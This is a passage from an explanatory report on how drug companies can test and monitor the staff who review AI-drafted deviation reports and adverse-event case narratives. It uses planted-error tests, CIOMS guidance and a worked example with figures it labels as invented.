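A drug company could adapt much of this for the staff who approve AI-written deviation reports. It would build a library of known errors, including some from each site, and set the time allowed and the reference documents available for each review. The US Pharmacopeia advises that no more than about 10% of the vials in an inspector's test should be defective. A similar limit would suit the test drafts, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Reviewers would take the test several times, at least once at the end of a working day, without exceeding a maximum false alarm rate, and would repeat it every year.

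When scoring reviewers on AI drafts, the company should depart from the Knapp method and decide whether an error counts by the harm it could do. The Knapp method sorts defects by how often people find them, so a particle that inspectors rarely notice falls into the accept zone and does not count against them. This is reasonable when the limit is human eyesight and the smallest particles are the hardest to see. But an AI summary might leave out a failed sterility test, and if only 20% of reviewers noticed, the Knapp rule would exclude that omission from the score.

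Time is a larger obstacle. At ten seconds per vial, an inspector can check 1,000 vials, 100 of them defective, in just under three hours. At ten minutes per draft, reviewing 1,000 drafts would take 167 hours, about a month of work. A more realistic test might have three sessions of 40 drafts, with four errors in each session. That still takes 20 hours per person, and catching all 12 errors would show only that a reviewer's detection rate is probably above 78%, so the company would have to base its main conclusion on the whole team's results.

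Reviewers also remember the reports they read. An inspector can check the same vial ten times without recognising it, but a reviewer who has found a wrong batch number in a report will know where to look next time. Testers therefore need several reports with the same kind of error. Some will be harder than others, so a reviewer's score may fall in the second session only because of the reports she received. Testers can separate the difficulty of the reports from changes in a reviewer's performance by giving different reviewers the reports in different orders.

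Several other differences make text harder to test than vials:

- The particle is inside the vial, but the evidence of an AI error may be in another document that the reviewer has to open.
- A laboratory can confirm that a particle is glass, while experts may disagree about whether a deviation is medium or high risk. A test limited to cases on which they agree will be easier than the real work.
- An inspector only has to remove a bad vial. A reviewer has to correct a bad draft, and can add a new mistake.
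- Glass looks the same every year, but a new model version may make errors that are not in the library.

Drapeau prefers a comparison with the media fill, a test used in sterile drug factories. Staff replace the drug with a liquid that feeds bacteria, run the whole filling process, and check whether anything grows. A failure can come from the room, the equipment or someone's technique, so the test covers all of them together. The comparison fits AI review well because a released error can come from the model, the screen or the reviewer. But a test modeled on a media fill would give little information about which errors a particular reviewer misses, so a company would still need a defect library.

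He also argues that a person should be qualified to use one version of one system for one task, rather than "AI qualified" in general, and that any change should mean reassessing the qualification. Under that rule, an approver at Bhandari's client who had passed a test on sterile manufacturing would not have been qualified to approve packaging deviations. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers can spot a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation, an altered fact under realistic time pressure, or a model that has gone beyond its intended use.

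A full retest after every change would take a lot of staff time. If 30 reviewers each use four systems, and suppliers update each system three times a year, the company would need 360 tests a year. At 20 hours each, that is 7,200 hours, or roughly four full-time jobs. A quicker approach is to run the new version on the old test cases first and look for new kinds of error. If there are none, a short test shared among the team may be enough. If the new version starts to leave out failed test results, the company should test everyone who approves its drafts on that omission before putting the new version into use.

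## Drug safety reports: a complete evaluation worked through

An individual case safety report describes what happened to one patient who took a medicine. Drug companies process each report in a set series of steps. A serious error can enter at almost any step, so the steps determine where evaluators have to check for errors.

### From receipt to submission

The clock starts on day zero, when the company first has enough information for a valid case. That means an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event, as Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues explain in *FROM TEXT TO SIGNAL*. The fainting case shows what happens next:

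1. Triage. Staff confirm that the pharmacist's message contains all four elements, check whether they already have the case, and decide how urgent it is.
2. Data entry. They record the woman's age, the drug, the dose, the dates and the outcome.
3. Seriousness. The two nights in hospital make the case serious.
4. Coding. Staff replace the reporter's words with standard terms from the MedDRA dictionary, so "fainted" becomes "syncope".
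5. Narrative. Someone writes a short account of what happened, in order.
6. Quality review and medical assessment. A colleague checks the entries, and a physician judges whether the drug may have caused the faint.
7. Submission. The company sends the case to regulators.

The deadline depends on how the company classified the case. The European limits come from EMA, and its *EudraVigilance* lists which reports the European database accepts. The US rules are in eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*.

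| | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 15 days, wherever the reaction happened | 90 days, if it happened in the European Economic Area |
| US | 15 calendar days if the reaction is also unexpected, meaning that the drug's label does not list it. Otherwise, in the next periodic report | In the next periodic report |

Companies submit US periodic reports quarterly for the first three years after a drug's approval and yearly after that. They have 60 days to submit a yearly report, so if a company wrongly classes a serious, unexpected American case as non-serious, the case could arrive 14 months late.

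Periodic reports to the FDA do not cover ordinary reports from other countries. Suppose the company also sells the blood pressure tablet in the United States, where the label does not mention fainting. Omitting the hospital stay would delay the European report by up to 75 days, and the FDA might never receive the case.

The international guideline behind these procedures, EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, and the FDA issued its version the same month. EMA has yet to revise its own detailed guidance to match, and its *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* directs companies to apply the international text in the meantime. A company writing its test plan now should therefore check its definitions against the new guideline.

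### Where generative AI is used

Developers have tried generative AI at most of these steps. It can search journals for cases, translate foreign reports (the task Hakim and colleagues built their guardrails for) and extract data for the database. *Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting* describes how Google's Gemini drafted narratives from 30 published case reports about semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. The summary that misreported an emergency room visit as a hospital admission came from a similar experiment.

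Companies have to look for side effects of their products in scientific articles, and specialists still do most of this reading. GSK has published results for this literature screening. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues gave a commercial language model 89 articles that a specialist had already assessed. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

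| Task | Correct | Highest true failure rate that fits the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Find reportable adverse events | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| Find pregnancy information | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Find possible safety signals | 29 of 29 | 10% |
| Summarise the abstract | 89 of 89 | 3% |
| Summarise the full article | 84 of 89 | 11% |

The model also raised no false alarms about adverse events in the other 64 abstracts. But 28% of the abstracts in the test reported an adverse event, and in a routine search the share may be far lower. CIOMS warns that a test with too many positive cases makes a system's alerts look more reliable than they are. Even with no false alarms in 64 abstracts, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 4.6%. At that rate, a search that returned 1,000 abstracts, 20 of them reporting an adverse event, would produce 45 false alerts.

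The five failed summaries came from articles with complex tables, and the team did not test text inside images. A company could write both limits into its approved context of use.

The model needed 30 minutes for the whole set, compared with an estimated 890 minutes for a person. Glaser and colleagues call this 97% saving theoretical because it leaves out the time people would spend checking the model's answers. If a specialist spent five minutes checking each article, the total would be 475 minutes and the saving would fall to 47%. The researchers hope that people will eventually not need to review every article. Their test does not show how many of the model's errors a reviewer would catch in the meantime.

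A study from a software vendor did include a reviewer, but its design could not answer that question either. Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, in *HUMAN-IN-THE-LOOP AI-ASSISTED FULL TEXT REVIEW FOR SAFETY EVIDENCE IDENTIFICATION*, had an experienced reviewer accept or reject AI suggestions on about 500 articles, then used the reviewer's decisions as the correct answers. By this standard, the AI's sensitivity was 98.77%, but it would have been 100% if the reviewer had accepted every suggestion unread. To find out what a reviewer misses, testers need correct answers that do not come from that reviewer. The published figures are also inconsistent, because the overall accuracy of 97.87% is lower than both the sensitivity and the specificity (98.22%), and it should lie between them.

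### What CIOMS advises

The CIOMS report of December 2025 is the most detailed consensus on AI in drug safety so far. Regulators, companies and academics wrote it, and 46 organisations sent more than 1,000 comments on the draft, according to *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (Durand, 2025). Four pieces of its advice concern human review.

The more harm an undetected mistake could do, the more closely people should monitor the system. A company that wants to run a major process without human oversight should justify this with a risk assessment.

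To counter complacency, CIOMS suggests exercises with mock data, or with simulated false positives that staff check in a training environment. False positives are a strange choice for narratives because they would teach an officer to question a hospital stay that the AI invented, while the fainting case went wrong because the AI left out a real one. It makes sense to simulate omissions as well.

**Allow for rare errors.** Because of the low prevalence effect, very accurate systems may need their own monitoring strategies.

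A company might start by having people review a large share of the output and then reduce the checks gradually. It could check less often, in smaller samples or in less depth, if indicators it chose in advance and expert examination of the output both support this. If the system begins to miss signs of seriousness, staff could review every case it has classed as non-serious until they understand the problem.

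CIOMS does not specify a required detection rate, how many errors to plant or what result would justify fewer checks. It acknowledges that drug safety has little experience of testing people and AI as a team. It says such a test should at least allow for differences between reviewers, and suggests asking whether people can readily spot the AI's errors and whether the whole process works better than a fully manual one.

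The working group chose broad principles because it expected detailed instructions to go out of date quickly. A single detection rate would not suit every company, because the number of released errors also depends on how often the model is wrong. A limit on released errors is more useful, but each company must choose and defend its own.

### Rating the risk before counting the reviewer

Before deciding how much to test, the company should rate the tool's risk as if nobody reviewed its drafts. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for validating AI agents in drug development that rates risk this way, before counting any controls. Human review is one of those controls, so the company has to test it as part of the workflow.

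A company using the framework defines the system's context and risk, sets up basic controls such as restricted permissions, tests how the system behaves, and documents the evidence. The behavioural tests cover both the output and the steps that led to it. They also check whether the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent harm.

The risk score is

*R* = *A* × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

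*A* runs from 1 for a system that only retrieves information to 10 for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The other terms are multipliers that start at 1 and increase as errors become harder to undo, harder to explain or more dangerous to patients.

A tool that summarises has an *A* of 2. If a company sets each multiplier for a narrative tool at 1.25, the score is 3.9, which is in the lowest of five risk categories. If the company decides that safety reporting is a safety-critical action, the patient multiplier becomes 3. The score rises only to 9.4, but a special rule for patient safety then puts the tool in the second-highest category. One debatable judgement therefore determines whether the company tests the tool lightly or very thoroughly. Although the tool only writes, the stricter rating seems wiser because an error can leave regulators unaware of a serious reaction.

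Burugupalli and colleagues developed the framework from 113 publications, a comparison of existing standards, interviews with 18 specialists and a series of workshops. AstraZeneca funded the work and carried it out with IQVIA and Nvidia. The team applied the framework to two real AstraZeneca systems, one for analysing how common diseases are and how doctors treat them, and one for choosing clinical trial sites. Two other examples were illustrative. None of the four handles safety reports. The framework is also meant for agents that plan several steps and use other software, so applying it to a simple drafting tool goes beyond its intended use.

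These examples show what the framework would require of a company, but they don't test whether meeting those requirements prevents errors. The multipliers are also illustrative, and three of the four systems dropped into a lower risk category when the researchers used smaller ones. The researchers plan to evaluate the framework over 12 to 18 months on three to five systems in at least two organisations. The main measures may include whether different assessors assign the same risk category, how long validation takes and how many known types of failure it finds. Counting the errors that reviewers miss in routine work would also be useful.

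### An evaluation of a narrative tool

The company, the tool and all the numbers in this evaluation are invented. The company processes 10,000 cases a year, and its 20 drug safety officers review narratives drafted by AI.

**Approved context.** The tool may draft narratives from typed English reports about marketed drugs. It may not process attachments, reports in other languages, pregnancy cases or clinical trial cases, some of which have a seven-day deadline. The officer must see the source beside the draft, decide for herself whether the case is serious, and have at least ten minutes to review the case. The company's procedures set these conditions, but the software does not enforce them.

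Two physicians write 50 errors to plant in drafts within the approved context and 25 to plant in drafts outside it. Some errors omit a hospital stay, and others omit that the reaction came back when the patient restarted the drug, which is strong evidence that the drug caused it. The physicians do not plant slightly different MedDRA terms because, as CIOMS points out, several terms can be acceptable for the same words.

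**Reviewers.** All 20 officers take part, since they will do the real work. Each reviews 100 drafts within the approved context, including five with a planted error, and 25 drafts outside it, including two or three with one. Two officers see each error. At ten minutes per draft, the test takes each officer about 21 hours.

**Challenge requests.** The company is considering a filter that would send unsuitable cases to staff who write narratives without AI. It tests the filter with 100 forbidden cases and 400 permitted ones.

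**Acceptance limits.** Before the test, the company decides that:

- the workflow may not release a larger share of serious errors than staff do without AI, either within the approved context or outside it
- officers must detect at least half of the planted errors of each type
- officers may wrongly reject or change no more than 10% of sound drafts

The company also needs to know how often the model makes errors and how good the manual process is. Experts therefore check the model's real drafts and older, manually written cases against their sources.

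| What the company measures | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Cases outside the approved context | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Drafts with a serious error, in context | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| Drafts with a serious error, out of context | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Planted errors detected, in context | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Planted errors detected, out of context | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Detected errors corrected | 81 of 90 (90%) |
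| False alarms, in context | 95 of 1,900 (5%) |
| Forbidden cases stopped by the filter | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Permitted cases stopped by the filter | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Manual cases with a released error, of the kind the tool may draft | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Manual cases with a released error, of the kind it may not draft | 8 of 400 (2%) |

The experts' work is the most expensive part. At 15 minutes each, checking 3,600 drafts and manual cases takes 900 hours, more than twice as long as the officers' test. A company that skipped the experts' work would know its detection rate but not whether the tool had made its records better or worse.

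Within the approved context, the workflow releases a serious error in 0.37% of cases, compared with 1% for the manual process. This rate would rise to only about 0.8% even if the model's error rate, the detection rate and the correction rate were all at the unfavourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals. The manual figure is also uncertain, so the workflow is probably better than the old process, but this has not been proved.

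Outside the approved context, the workflow releases an error in 6.4% of cases. This is more than three times the manual rate, so the tool does not meet the limit.

It also fails on one type of error. The 100 reviews of planted errors in context break down as follows:

| Type of error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 18 of 20 |
| Wrong value | 15 of 20 |
| Reversed meaning | 14 of 20 |
| Invented fact | 14 of 20 |
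| Omitted fact | 9 of 20 |

The company could redesign the screen so that officers notice more omissions, or it could install the filter. It cannot do both at once, so it wants to know which would prevent more errors.

### Adding up the released errors

The total number of released errors is the number within the approved context plus the number outside it. Each count is the number of cases multiplied by the released error rate, *e* × (1 − *d* × *c*). The table shows each step.

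| In one year | In context | Out of context |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,500 | 500 |
| Drafts with a serious error | 95 | 50 |
| Errors detected | 66.5 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 59.9 | 18 |
| Errors released | 35.2 | 32 |

The company releases about 67 serious errors a year. Only one case in 20 is outside the approved context, but these cases produce nearly half of the released errors.

Suppose the new screen raises detection within the approved context from 70% to 80%. This is an ambitious target, because if the whole gain came from omissions, officers would have to catch 19 of 20 omissions instead of nine. The filter stops 80% of out-of-context cases, so staff write 400 narratives by hand. At the measured error rate of 2%, they would release eight errors.

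| Change | In context | Out of context, drafted by AI | Out of context, written by staff | Total released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 32.0 | 0 | 67 |
| Detection raised to 80% | 26.6 | 32.0 | 0 | 59 |
| Filter stops 80% | 35.2 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 50 |
| Both | 26.6 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 41 |

The filter prevents about 18 errors and the better screen about nine. If the company had forgotten to account for the manual route, it would have estimated that the filter prevents 26.

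The filter remains the better choice if staff release errors in fewer than about 4.3% of the cases they write by hand. Based on the sample of 400 manual cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.9% to 3.9%, so this conclusion looks fairly safe.

Stopping permitted cases does little harm in this example. The filter would wrongly send about 190 of them to the manual route each year, where staff would release roughly one more error than the AI workflow would. The extra work matters more. If writing a narrative by hand takes 30 minutes longer than reviewing a draft, the 590 cases the filter stops would add 295 hours of work a year. Adding a one-minute screen to each in-context review would add 158 hours.

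### The assumptions, and what happens when one changes

The calculation depends on several assumptions that the company should write down beside the result:

- Officers detect as many errors at work as in the test. They probably detect fewer, because 5% of the in-context test drafts contained an error, compared with 1% of real ones.
- Officers process every draft they receive. If they sent some out-of-context drafts back, the company would release fewer errors.
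- The cases that pass the filter are no riskier than the ones it stops. A filter that catches only obvious cases could leave the most deceptive ones behind.
- Officers do not add serious errors to sound drafts. They needlessly reject or change about 470 a year, and if one in 100 of those changes introduced a serious error, the company would release about five more.

Many companies will not know how many out-of-context cases they have, so the next table varies that number. Everything else stays the same, including the total of 10,000 cases.

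| Out-of-context cases a year | Errors prevented by raising detection | Errors prevented by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 500 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 35.2 |

The company should install the filter first if there are more than about 250 out-of-context cases a year, and otherwise improve the screen first. The audit found 50 such cases in 1,000, which suggests a true number between about 370 and 650 a year, so the company can choose the filter with some confidence. Testing its reviewers without auditing its inputs would have given the company no basis for this decision.

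The detection rate is less certain. Each officer reviewed five in-context errors, and if results from the same officer have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 reviews provide about as much information as 56 independent ones. The true rate could then be between 58% and 82%, which means 25 to 45 released errors a year within the approved context. To have an 80% chance of confirming that the new screen raised detection from 70% to 80%, the company would need about 290 independent reviews of planted errors with each of the old and new screens.

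### Checks after launch

The company installs the filter, redesigns the screen and repeats the test. Suppose officers now detect 80% of errors in context, including more than half of the omissions. The company then launches the tool with three live checks:

- Each month, ten planted errors go into the live queue, about one for every 83 cases. The software prevents them from reaching a regulator.
- A second officer independently reviews a random 20% of cases. The company reduces this to 5% only after two quarters in which officers stay within the limit for planted errors and the second reviews find no new type of serious error.
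- An auditor checks 100 random drafts a month against the approved context, to see what the filter lets through.

If officers detect 80% of errors, they should miss about six of the 30 planted in a quarter. The company decides to act if they miss 11 or more. If the results are independent and detection is still 80%, officers will miss that many by chance in about 3% of quarters. If detection has fallen to 60%, the company has a 71% chance of finding out within one quarter.

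EMA's monthly notices can't replace these checks. EMA tells each company how well it met the 15- and 90-day limits, but if an officer approves the fainting case as non-serious and the company submits it on day 60, the report will presumably count as on time.

When the company has to act, it can follow CIOMS's suggestion and have a second officer review every case classed as non-serious, starting with recent ones that could still meet the 15-day deadline. It may also have to switch the tool off. CIOMS recommends including important AI systems in the company's business continuity plan, which here means planning for about 830 cases a month to return to the manual route. The company therefore needs enough officers who can still write a narrative from the source documents, and it needs to give them regular practice.
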